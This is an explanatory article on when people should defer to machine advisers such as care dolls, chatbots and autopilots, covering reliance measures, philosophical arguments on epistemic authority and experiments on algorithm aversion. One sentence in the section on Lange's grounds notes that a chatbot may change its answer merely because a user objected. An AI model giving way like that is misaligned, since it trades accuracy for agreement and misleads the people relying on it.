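# Robots as advisers and decision makers: when to follow a machine's recommendation

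## What machine advisers do and how their advice becomes action

A machine adviser is any automated system that recommends an action to a person. The word robot covers only those with a physical body, mobile or not, such as a device in an older person's flat that gives spoken reminders to take tablets. A virtual robot is an animated figure on a screen. A chatbot, a route planner or a warning message in a cockpit is only software. In every case, the person must decide whether to do what the machine recommends.

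Several fields have worked on that question, often with little contact between them. Engineers have studied pilots and control-room operators, psychologists have compared human judgement with formulas, and philosophers have asked when people should accept someone else's judgement in place of their own. Roboticists and medical researchers took up the question later.

### From input to action

Local governments in South Korea give talking dolls to older people who live alone. One model, Hyodol, has a soft body and acts like a grandchild. According to Khaleej Times' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), it uses the chatbot ChatGPT to converse and also runs scripts that the company's head based on interviews with older people. It reminds users about meals and medication.

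Suppose a woman of 78 mentions to such a doll that she feels dizzy and has not eaten since yesterday. The microphone picks up her words, and software converts them to text and combines the text with any other data it holds, perhaps a record of her meals and sleep. The software then produces a recommendation, using either a script that links dizziness to a fixed reply or a language model that generates one. The loudspeaker plays the recommendation, which is to lie down, drink something and call the doctor. The woman weighs this against her own experience of dizziness that passed, forms an intention, and then either picks up the telephone or does not.

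The advice can fail at any stage, including the first, when the machine gathers information. CNA Lifestyle's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* describes such a failure. Alex Rawdin, a financial adviser in Philadelphia, asked a chatbot for help losing weight and followed the high-fat, low-carbohydrate diet it recommended. Several weeks later he remembered that his doctor wanted him to eat less animal protein because he had a history of kidney stones. The chatbot had not asked about this, and when he told it, it recommended that he stop the diet.

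People can be slow to act on a machine's advice even when it is sound. The Korea Herald's *Can AI robots replace family?* describes Kim Choong-ki, in his 60s, whose Hyodol doll constantly reminds him to drink water, take his medicine, eat and go outside. The nagging annoyed him at first, but he gradually began to get up earlier, take walks and exercise again, and he credits the doll. We can't tell from his account how much the reminders helped and how much the company did, since he also felt "so empty" when the doll was away for a month of repairs.

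If the user consents, the Hyodol doll's recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain also go to a welfare worker, who may step in even when the user ignores the doll.

### Who holds the last word

A machine can inform, recommend, act unless someone stops it, or decide alone. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea turns to AI, robots to tackle looming care worker shortage* (2026) describes a South Korean road map for welfare and care that includes several of these roles. The government plans to test a system in 400 households that links fire, gas and motion sensors with wearable devices and speakers, and alerts a caregiver to unusual changes. This system informs the caregiver, who works out what the change means and what to do about it. The government also plans to let people describe their circumstances in everyday language from 2027, so that software can recommend welfare programmes they may qualify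 for from more than 5,000. People then decide whether to apply. Finally, the government aims to pay some universal benefits, including child allowances, without any application. That comes close to a machine deciding alone, although people wrote the rule it applies.

An autopilot flies the aircraft until a pilot takes over, so a pilot who does nothing lets its choices go ahead, whereas a person who ignores a recommendation has in effect rejected it. Lee and See give an example of inaction at sea in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*. The automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

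Delegation means letting the machine make the decision rather than advise on it, whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or decides alone. The distinction between advice and delegation is less clear in practice. A caregiver who approves every recommendation without reading it keeps the formal right to refuse, but the machine's output determines what happens.

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew a finer scale, with ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the person does everything. At the fourth the computer suggests a single option, at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at the tenth it acts without regard to the person. In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens published a refinement that separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer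 can automate each stage to a different degree. The doll in the illustration automates the first two almost completely and proposes a choice at the third, but the woman carries out the action herself, by telephone.

### Trust, reliance and the rate of following

Lee and See distinguish trusting a machine from relying on it. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which for a machine adviser means acting on its advice. Lee and See link the two through a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated controller but have no time to switch it on, while someone with no better source may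 act on advice they do not much trust.

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and a machine's real capabilities. They say trust should also be specific, because one machine can be good at one function and poor at another. The woman with the doll may have good reason to trust its clock for when to take her tablets, but very little reason to trust its view of her dizziness.

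Trust of the right strength still does not settle whether a particular piece of advice deserves to be followed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI decision support, which is research on AI systems in general and not on robots. They call it overreliance when people accept incorrect advice and underreliance when they reject correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Any single piece of advice ends in one of four cells:

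| | The person follows the advice | The person does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

The rate at which people follow a machine's advice is the share of cases in the left-hand column. This rate includes both correct acceptance and overreliance, so readers can learn little from it unless they also know how often the advice was right and which advice people followed.

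Suppose a machine gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Anna follows exactly those 80 and rejects the other 20. Ben also follows 80, but chooses them without regard to quality, so on average he follows 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones, and rejects 16 right ones and 4 wrong ones. Both follow the machine 80% of the time, but Anna decides well in all 100 cases and Ben in an average of 68. Clara follows every recommendation and decides well in 80 cases. She overrelies every time the machine is wrong, but still does better than Ben. If the machine were right in only 30 cases, Clara would decide well in only those 30.

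Raees and Papangelis also point out that people can agree with a machine without relying on it. Someone who takes a tablet at eight every morning and hears a reminder at eight has agreed with the doll, but the doll may have changed nothing. To detect influence, researchers need to know what the person would have done without the advice. Most of the experiments in the review therefore asked for one decision before the advice and another after it, and the formulas for measuring reliance build on the difference between the two. Nearly all the experiments tested novices, and about a third simulated the AI, so they are a better guide to how inexperienced people treat unfamiliar advice than to what professionals do with a system they know.

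Using the table also requires knowing whether the advice was right. In an experiment the researcher knows this, but at home it may never become clear, and the outcome can mislead. If the dizzy woman calls the doctor and nothing is wrong with her, the recommendation to call may still have been right given the information available that morning.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over available information that contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of an algorithm's advice by someone who would accept the same advice from a human.

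### From prediction formulas to chatbots

The oldest evidence on machine advice concerns fixed rules that a clerk could apply, with little use of machines. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using the facts of a case. A clinician combines them by judgement, while the statistical method puts them through a fixed rule, such as a weighted sum or an actuarial table. Meehl collected about twenty studies on questions such as who would succeed in training and which prisoners would offend again. In nearly all of them the rule did about as well as the clinician or better. He compared the quality of the predictions but did not examine what clinicians would do if they were given the rule's answer.

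Researchers began studying how people respond to automated systems when computers entered cockpits, ships' bridges and control rooms. Lee and See cite pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take manual control as it crashed their Airbus A320, and paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In 1997 Parasuraman and Victor Riley named these two failures misuse and disuse, which correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance. A year later Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues reported on experienced pilots who received a false engine-fire warning in a simulator. All of them shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they would not do so on such a warning alone. Evidently, researchers learn more by observing how people use a machine's advice than by asking them.

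During the 1990s, a separate line of research found that people respond to computers socially. Lee and See describe studies by Clifford Nass and others, using only software, in which the wording of advice affected its appeal. Dominant users tended to prefer computers that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tended to prefer the more tentative "Perhaps you should do this". Roboticists who built coaches and companions in the following decades could also give the adviser a face, a voice and a body.

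ChatGPT's release in 2022 then brought advice on almost any subject to the general public. The cockpit researchers had studied a different problem, because an autopilot has a narrow task, a trained operator and a record of failures that engineers can inspect. A chatbot takes questions about diet, law or marriage from people with no training in its use, and nobody can give them its error rate for their question. Professionals sometimes refer people to chatbots. CNA Lifestyle reports that Julie Bernstein, a 76-year-old vegan in Michigan, turned to ChatGPT for protein-rich menus because her doctor, short of ideas, had suggested it.

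### How common machine advice is now

A large part of the public already uses software alone for health questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they use AI chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is the kind of recommendation in the illustration of the doll. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports on a second poll, in which 32% of adults had turned to chatbots for health information in the past year.

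Chatbot use has grown quickly. In the June survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% who had ever used one in August 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. Among those who use chatbots for health, 95% call the information at least somewhat helpful. That figure measures satisfaction, and someone who relied too much on wrong advice without noticing would also count as satisfied.

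Robots that give advice at home are far rarer, and the figures are weaker. Hyodol's maker says around 14,500 of its dolls are in use in South Korea, including those that are privately owned, rented out by governments or kept in nursing homes. *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, reports worldwide sales of close to 20.1 million consumer robots in 2024. Of these, 97% were for domestic tasks. The federation registered only 536 sales of robots for care at home, but that is a single year's sales and isn't directly comparable with Hyodol's count of dolls in use. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which summarises the next edition, reports sales of almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, though the federation warns that its sample of suppliers changes and strongly discourages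 comparing editions.

The people most likely to have a care robot are also among the least likely to consult a chatbot. In the June survey, 17% of Americans aged 65 and over used chatbots for health, compared with 44% of those under 30. South Korea intends to put mobile care robots into homes after 2030 to keep people company, monitor their health and detect risks. Under its current programme for older adults, a caregiver typically visits once or twice a week for 30 minutes to an hour. For someone who lives alone, a robot could be the only adviser in the home between visits.

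## When deferring to a machine is the reasonable choice

Deferring to a machine means adopting its verdict because the machine gave it, even when that verdict contradicts one's own first judgement. Philosophers worked out when it is reasonable to defer to human experts, and a few have recently extended the theory to AI software. Their arguments depend on how reliable the adviser is and what the person already knows. Whether the adviser has a body makes no difference, so the arguments apply to a care robot as much as to a chatbot.

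### Replacing one's own reasons

In the 1980s the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify an authority, such as a government, in telling people what to do. His answer, the normal justification thesis, was that people may act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority's directives than by following their own judgement. Where that holds, the directive replaces the person's own view of what to do rather than counting as one more consideration, which philosophers call preemption.

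Linda Zagzebski extended the idea from action to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. On her account, a person should treat someone as an authority when she conscientiously judges that adopting their belief is more likely to get her the truth than working the matter out herself. The authority's belief then replaces her other reasons on the question. According to Baril's review of the book, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in this sense.

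The main argument for preemption concerns the adviser's track record. Suppose an adviser is right more often than the person who consults it. If she follows it every time, she makes mistakes only as often as it does. If she gives her own reasons some weight, she will sometimes go against the adviser, and in those cases she relies on the less reliable source. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a handbook chapter that shares its title with Zagzebski's book, quotes Raz's conclusion that she can reach the authority's level only by letting its judgement replace hers altogether.

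In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann defends preemption with a numerical example. An authority gives a claim a probability of 55%, and a layperson gives it 10%. The layperson considers the authority twice as trustworthy as herself, so she weights the two figures at two thirds and one third and arrives at 40%. She still thinks the claim is probably false, although the authority, whom she trusts more than herself, thinks it is probably true.

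Grundmann also argues that a person's own reasoning can become unusable once she knows what the authority thinks. Suppose Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic, says that 175,998 plus 22,453 makes 198,451. If someone else then does the sum in her head, getting the same answer changes nothing, and getting a different one means she has probably made a mistake. Grundmann assumes that the authority is probably right about questions of this kind and has already considered whatever relevant evidence she has. Grundmann (2026), in *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, extends this into a general theory that still allows laypeople to scrutinise experts.

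Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the same position for machines before rejecting it. Some philosophers doubt that software can be an authority, because it has no beliefs and does not intend to tell anyone anything. Lange replies that authority depends on a superior position and reliability, and that some systems already have both in narrow fields. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, also defend the possibility that AI can be an authority, and add that it may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. For someone deciding whether to take a tablet that software recommends, how often the software is right matters much more than whether it has beliefs.

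### What a disagreement tells the person

Simple arithmetic can test the track-record argument. Suppose every question has two possible answers, a person is right 70% of the time and a machine is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Over 100 questions the average result is:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
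|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 63 | 7 |
| **Person wrong** | 27 | 3 |

The person and the machine disagree on 34 questions, and the machine is right on 27 of them, or about 79%. That is below its usual 90% because the person's disagreement is some evidence that the machine is wrong. But it is still far above half, so a person who cannot tell which 7 the machine got wrong should side with it every time.

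This conclusion holds even if the errors are not independent. However the errors overlap, the machine is right on 20 more questions in every 100 than the person. When the two disagree, the machine is right between 75% of the time, if it errs only where the person is right, and 100% of the time, if it errs only where the person errs too. The size of the machine's advantage matters more than the overlap. Jäger remarks that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. With independent errors, the better of those two would be right in only 53% of their disagreements.

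The rival to preemption is the total evidence view, on which the person should weigh the authority's verdict together with her own reasons. Jennifer Lackey, one of its leading defenders, answered the track-record argument by arguing that an expert's word might weigh so much that it always wins. Grundmann called this ad hoc, because it picks the weight to suit the result. In the example, though, the weight follows from the error rates. The machine's verdict favours its answer by 9 to 1, and the person's favours hers by only 7 to 3. When the two disagree, the combined odds are 27 to 7 for the machine, which is again 79%. A person can therefore weigh her own reasons and still be right 90% of the time, so Raz's claim that only complete replacement will achieve this is too strong.

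Complete replacement also gives the wrong level of confidence. A person who sets her own view aside would be 90% confident in every answer, but she should be about 95% confident when she and the machine agree, since 63 of those 66 answers are right, and 79% when they disagree. Jäger reports a similar argument from the philosopher Katherine Dormandy, who holds that an authority's belief plus an independent reason supports a claim better than the authority's belief alone.

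Grundmann's layperson at 40% is counting her evidence twice if the authority has already taken into account everything behind her 10%. In that case, she should have moved to 55%. If her 10% rests on something the authority has never seen, she is right to stay below 55%. The dispute between the two views therefore depends heavily on what the authority has taken into account.

### Reasons the adviser does not have

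Jäger uses a story about the logician Józef Bocheński to show that an authority may lack good reasons that the layperson has, and that the layperson often can't tell whether this is so. When Bocheński was training as a pilot, his instructor asked him to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, he decided to cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, said 5,500 feet was enough and named a different route. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor set off in his own plane without answering, and Bocheński eventually followed.

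Preemptionists accept a version of this point. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* limits preemption to cases where the layperson has no reason to think she has relevant evidence the expert has not considered. Grundmann believes this condition typically holds for human experts, who know the kinds of things laypeople notice. For example, a doctor has heard thousands of patients describe dizziness and asks about whatever they leave out.

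Grundmann's premise that the authority has already considered the layperson's evidence is much less safe when the authority is a machine. A machine adviser has only the information that its sensors, its records and the user supply, and it may not prompt the user for more. The chatbot that recommended a high-fat diet to Alex Rawdin had no information about his kidney stones, so the premise was false in his case, and Rawdin could have worked this out from the conversation.

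Lange argues that the standard objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine. Users who know that a system has a good record may assume it has already accounted for their own reasons, and so defer to it more completely than they would to a person. Systems that select what people see can also make it harder to notice when something has gone wrong, especially because a machine does not hesitate or show doubt as a human expert might. A doctor who adopts an opaque diagnosis also gives up her own grounds for a belief without gaining new ones.

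These objections apply to some machines more than others. The objection that machines express no doubt and give no reasons fits an image classifier that outputs a single label. It fits a chatbot less well, since a chatbot can print caveats and reasons, though these may be a poor guide to how it reached the answer. The worry about users' assumptions is more general, because it can arise with any machine that has a good reputation and an incomplete set of facts.

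Lackey raises a further problem in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, which is that the expert may have bad motives. A person who has put her own reasons aside has little basis for noticing that an adviser is exploiting her. Lange lists freedom from social and economic pressure among the attractions of machine authorities. But even if the software is free of such pressure, the company that sells it may well earn more from some recommendations than from others.

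### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

Lange proposes a total evidence view with a strong default toward deference. The user should defer to a machine that has proved more reliable than she is, unless one of four grounds leads her to withhold or reconsider deference: the question lies outside the machine's validated domain, the machine shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has evidence the machine probably did not take into account.

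It is easy to see when a narrow tool is being used outside its domain. Testing a program on photographs of moles does not give it authority on rashes. A chatbot answers questions about both in the same style, and nothing on the screen shows where its tested competence ends. Lange concludes that few current AI systems meet the requirements for authority, though some medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical validation. The default of deference therefore does not apply to most machine advisers that people use at home, and users have to judge each recommendation as evidence of uncertain weight.

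A machine that is right 90% of the time is wrong once in ten, so a single mistake does not establish a recurring error. Suppose a user checks ten pieces of advice and finds at least three wrong. A machine with 90% accuracy would do this badly only about 7% of the time, and one with 70% accuracy about 62% of the time. Three mistakes in ten are therefore a good reason to doubt an advertised accuracy of 90%, particularly if they all concern the same kind of question.

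When two comparably reliable authorities disagree, the user's own view can decide between them. Suppose two machines are each right 90% of the time, make independent errors and give opposite answers. Their answers cancel out, so a person who is right 70% of the time, independently of both, can break the tie and will be right in 70% of such cases, even though she should never override either machine if it were her only adviser. This assumes that the machines err independently, which is doubtful for two chatbots trained on much the same text. For the same reason, a second chatbot's agreement may add little.

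When a machine has not considered some piece of evidence, the user can often supply it. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) uses "guru" for an adviser to whom someone defers completely, and says that a person with extra evidence should believe what they expect the guru would believe if given that evidence. If the guru is a human expert who has left the room, the person has to guess. A chatbot user can type in the missing fact and read the new answer, as Rawdin eventually did. The user should state the fact without arguing for a conclusion, since a chatbot may also change its answer just because the user objected. A doll that runs a fixed script can't take in the new fact, so its owner must estimate the fact's effect herself or ask a person.

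A preemptionist could accept most of this list. Grundmann's version of preemption excludes only reasons that belong to the expert's field and the expert has probably considered. Laypeople may still use what he calls domain-independent reasons, such as the views of other experts. His example is Peter Duesberg, a respected molecular biologist who denied that a virus causes AIDS. A layperson could reject Duesberg's claim without judging any biology, because his colleagues had examined his arguments and rejected them. The two camps still disagree about whether a person may override an authority that has seen the same evidence just because she is sure the authority is wrong.

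### Knowing better and feeling sure

Lackey proposes that people follow an authority except when they are certain that it is wrong, and claims that this would work better than always deferring. Grundmann replies that people are bad at telling when they know better than the authority. He draws on the psychologist David Dunning, who found that people feel confident in a judgement when they can state reasons for it, when it comes to them easily, or when it fits what they already believe. Someone who knows little about a subject can feel confident for all of these reasons and still be wrong.

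Grundmann uses the Monty Hall puzzle as an illustration. A car is behind one of three doors, and a game-show contestant picks a door. The host opens another door, which he knows has no car behind it, and offers the contestant the remaining one. Switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds, yet about 85% of people stay with their first choice because the two doors seem equally likely to hide the car. How people's confidence affects their use of machine advice is an empirical question, but a contestant who rejected a machine's advice to switch would halve their chance of winning.

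Suppose the person's accuracy now varies. In a tenth of cases she is right 97% of the time, perhaps because she has special knowledge, and in the rest she is right 67% of the time. Her average is still 70%. The machine is right 90% of the time in both groups of cases.

| What the person does | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 90.0% |
| Overrides it only in her strong tenth | 90.7% |
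| Overrides it there and in another fifth of cases, where she merely feels sure | 86.1% |

Lackey is right that a policy with exceptions can beat constant deference, but the gain is small. In 1,000 decisions, overriding the machine in the 100 strong cases adds 7 right answers, because the person is 7 percentage points more accurate there. Overriding it in another 200 cases, where she only feels sure, loses 46 right answers, because the machine is 23 points more accurate in those.

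On the same figures, if she feels sure in her strong tenth and also in just over 3% of other cases, she loses the whole benefit of overriding the machine. At least 77% of her overrides must therefore be in cases where she really does know better. Without good evidence that she can identify those cases this reliably, she should defer.

Lange's fourth ground helps with the sorting because it depends on whether the person has a particular piece of evidence that the machine probably lacked, not on how sure she feels. For example, she may know that her doctor changed her tablets yesterday, or see a closed bridge that the route planner does not list. Grundmann similarly allows a patient to reject a doctor's conclusion from a brain scan that she is not in pain, because she knows her pain by a method the doctor does not have.

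As Lange words it, though, the ground is too easy to satisfy. It requires independent reasons that the machine plausibly did not consider, and almost any case has some detail that the machine missed, so a person who wants to ignore the advice will find one. The ground picks out something like the strong tenth only if it also requires that the missing fact would probably change a competent adviser's answer. Rawdin's kidney stones meet that requirement, but the feeling that one's own case is special does not.

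Deciding whether to defer is harder when the advice looks absurd. If a trusted doctor told a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, Zagzebski would allow the patient to stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann thinks this is inconsistent, since preemption rules out the medical reasons that make the advice look absurd. He would have the patient look for reasons from outside medicine, such as what other doctors think, because true claims can also strike laypeople as outrageous. His caution is less convincing for machines. Competent doctors rarely recommend something absurd by accident, whereas software can produce a ridiculous dose from a misplaced decimal point or a misheard word. An absurd answer from software is therefore evidence of a fault, and a call to a pharmacist will usually settle the question quickly.

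### From belief to action

The examples so far have treated all mistakes as equally bad. In practice, some are far worse than others, so it may be reasonable to act against a verdict even when one believes it.

Suppose the woman with the talking doll feels dizzy again and must choose between staying at home and going to hospital, and that a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit. If *p* is the probability of an emergency, the expected harm is 50*p* if she stays at home and 1 − *p* if she goes. Going is better when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so she should go if *p* exceeds 1/51, or just under 2%. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described thresholds of this kind for medical decisions in 1980.

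If the machine assigns a 95% probability to nothing being wrong, that leaves a 5% chance of an emergency, so staying at home has an expected loss of 2.5 and going has one of 0.95. She should go, even if she fully accepts that there is probably nothing wrong. Staying at home would be reasonable only if the machine's probability were above 98% and well calibrated, meaning that about 98 of every 100 people who receive such an assessment turn out to be fine.

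This calculation is compatible with preemption, since she can adopt the machine's probability unchanged and still go. She would be wrong to take "probably nothing" to mean "stay at home". Jäger points out that Zagzebski discusses authority in terms of outright belief, where a person either believes a claim or does not. To decide how to act, the person also needs the probability, which a doll that only says "You're fine" does not provide.

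The person's own evidence also matters more once she has to act. Suppose she notices a symptom that the machine did not consider and that is four times as common in emergencies as in harmless episodes. The odds of an emergency rise from 5:95 to 20:95, a probability of about 17%. If she instead knows of a reassuring fact that is four times as common in harmless episodes, the probability falls to about 1.3%, and she can stay at home. "Probably nothing" is the right verdict in both cases, but what she should do differs, and she can't tell which action is right if she defers to the verdict and forgets her own evidence.

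The ratio of 50 to 1 is an assumption, and it will differ between people. Suppose a trip to hospital would leave this woman exhausted and confused for days, so she considers a missed emergency only ten times as bad as a needless visit. Her threshold is then 1/11, or about 9%, and with the same 5% risk she may reasonably stay at home. The machine can estimate the risk correctly without having this information. A recommendation to act combines a forecast with a judgement of what matters, and unless the user has entered her priorities, that judgement comes from the designers or from an idea of a typical patient. A company that expects blame for missed emergencies but not for needless visits has a motive to set the threshold low.

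Raz's original thesis allows for this because it concerns the reasons that already apply to the person, including her own aims. An adviser that pursues some other goal does not meet his condition, however accurate its forecasts. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that the prospect of doing better is the wrong kind of reason for authority. Applied to machines, this means that a user who would do better by following her care robot's advice has a good reason to follow it, but this does not oblige her to obey or give the robot a right to her compliance. Lange confines his account to systems that supply information and leaves aside those that solve practical problems. Deference on moral questions raises further difficulties.

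### Average accuracy and the single case

Manufacturers usually report a machine's accuracy as an average over many cases, but the user wants to know about one. A machine that is right 95% of the time doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being right about her dizziness today. Suppose one dizzy spell in 20 is an emergency. A program that always answered "no emergency" would be right 95% of the time, but it would miss every emergency and give users no information about their own cases.

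An average can also conceal differences between groups. If a machine is right 95% of the time for four fifths of its users and 70% of the time for the rest, its overall accuracy is 90%. A user in the smaller group who is herself right 70% of the time gains nothing by deferring. If many of the people in the test data were young and she is 78, she may well be in that group, and Lange's ground of systematic bias then applies. Even within a group, the machine may do well with typical cases and badly with unusual ones. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) argues similarly that a human expert's authority on a particular question depends on how well founded her belief about that question is, which her general expertise does not guarantee.

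Figures for a narrower group are more relevant, but they come from fewer cases. Suppose a trial included 20 women over 75 with dizziness, and the machine was right about 18 of them. That is 90%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The machine could be nearly perfect, or slightly worse than the woman's own judgement.

Jäger suggests that the stakes should affect how carefully people choose their authorities, and someone whose life may depend on an answer has reason to ask for better evidence than someone choosing a film. For many machine advisers, that evidence does not exist. Raz also held that people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* bases a critique of his account on this condition. If nobody has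 tested a care robot's health advice on people like its owner, she cannot meet the condition, even if the robot happens to be very good.

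## How people weigh a machine's advice against their own judgement

Few people compare error rates before they accept or reject a machine's advice. Psychologists study how people respond to advice by asking them questions with known answers, offering advice and measuring how far they shift their answers towards it. Most of this research uses software without a robot, presenting the advice as a number labelled "algorithm", as the output of a statistical model or in a text chat.

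### First answer, advice, final answer

The standard method is the judge-adviser design, which Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley used in a 1995 study. The participant, or judge, answers a question unaided, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

For numerical answers, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

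Suppose a man looks at a photograph of a stranger and guesses that the stranger weighs 143 pounds. He is then advised that the answer is 163 pounds, and he settles on 149. He has moved 6 of the 20 pounds between his guess and the advice, so the weight he gives the advice is 6/20, or 0.3. Ignoring the advice would give 0 and adopting it would give 1. Researchers often count a move away from the advice as 0 and a move beyond it as 1. The measure works badly when the first guess is close to the advice. Someone who starts 1 pound away and moves 1 pound towards the advice gets a weight of 1, and the formula would divide by zero for someone who starts at 163.

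Averages can also hide how individuals behave. The average weight is 0.3 if everyone moves 30% of the way toward the advice, but also if three people in ten adopt the advice outright and the other seven ignore it.

People also tend to give too little weight to other people's advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) note in *Algorithm appreciation* that someone who receives one randomly chosen person's estimate should generally average it with their own, giving it a weight of 0.5. In practice, people move only 30% to 35% of the way toward the other person's estimate. A low weight on a machine's advice alone therefore doesn't show distrust of machines. An experiment has to compare it with the weight people give to equally good advice from a person.

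### Reliance in yes-or-no choices

When there are only two possible answers, the judge can't move part of the way towards the machine's advice, so she either switches or keeps her own answer. Researchers look at the cases where she and the machine disagreed at first, because agreement shows little about influence. In those cases, exactly one of them was right.

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for these disagreements in 2023, and von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) apply them in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was wrong and the machine was right, and is the share in which she switched to the machine's answer. Relative self-reliance covers the cases where she was right and the machine was wrong, and is the share in which she kept her answer. Someone who always made the right choice would score 1 on both.

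Take again a person who is right on 70 of 100 questions and a machine that is right on 90, with independent errors. They disagree on 34 questions. Suppose she handles those as follows:

| | She switches | She keeps her answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She was wrong, the machine right** | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| **She was right, the machine wrong** | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Her relative AI reliance is 18/27, or 0.67, and her relative self-reliance is 4/7, or 0.57. She and the machine were both right on another 63 questions, so she gets 63 + 18 + 4 = 85 right answers, more than the 70 she got on her own but fewer than the machine's 90.

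With this machine, her total is 63 + (27 × relative AI reliance) + (7 × relative self-reliance). Someone who follows the machine every time scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and gets 90 right. A relative self-reliance of 0 lowers her total by only 7 answers, while a relative AI reliance of 0 would lower it by 27. The two measures describe how a person treats advice, and how much each one affects the total depends on the error rates.

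According to Raees and Papangelis, 10 of the 22 experiments they reviewed use a simpler, traditional count of overreliance, which includes every wrong final answer after wrong advice, even if the person was wrong to begin with. In the example, the machine is wrong 10 times and the woman ends up wrong in 6 of those cases, so the traditional figure is 60%. But in 3 of the 6, she had started with the same wrong answer as the machine. That leaves 7 cases where the wrong advice could have changed her mind, and it did so in 3 of them, or 43%. Readers can't compare overreliance figures from two studies without checking which count each one used.

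### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Many businesses forecast without algorithms even though algorithms tend to do better. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms, and those that did made fewer forecasting errors.

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes leads people to abandon it. They ran five studies with more than 2,300 participants. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and used facts from real applications, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast how each student had later ranked among their classmates. A statistical model also forecast the rankings from the same kind of data.

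One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. A second group saw the model's results, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for ten more applicants would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it do better than the human. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. A driver who picks a slow route to work will probably not dwell on it, but may hesitate to use a route planner again if it picks the same route. The effect also appeared in a study where the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts,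 so people's attachment to their own judgement cannot fully explain it.

Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference. Their participants made an estimate, then saw advice. Some were told the advice came from other people, and the rest that it came from an algorithm. Both groups saw the same number, an average of earlier participants' estimates.

| Task | Participants | Weight of "algorithm" advice | Weight of "people" advice |
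|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' places in next week's chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers in the field to predict the result of the dating task. On average, the researchers wrongly predicted that people would give more weight to the human advice. The preference for the algorithm also made participants more accurate. In the first task, the advice was the average of 415 guesses and was only 1 pound off, so participants should have given it a weight well above 0.5. Those who gave it 0.45 came closer to that than those who gave it 0.30.

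Differences in design explain much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues never showed participants how the algorithm had performed. The control groups of Dietvorst and colleagues had not seen any performance either, and more people in them chose the model than the human. Both papers therefore suggest that people without experience of an algorithm are fairly willing to use it, and the aversion appears after they see it err. Later writers have often cited the 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms, which Dietvorst and colleagues did not claim to show.

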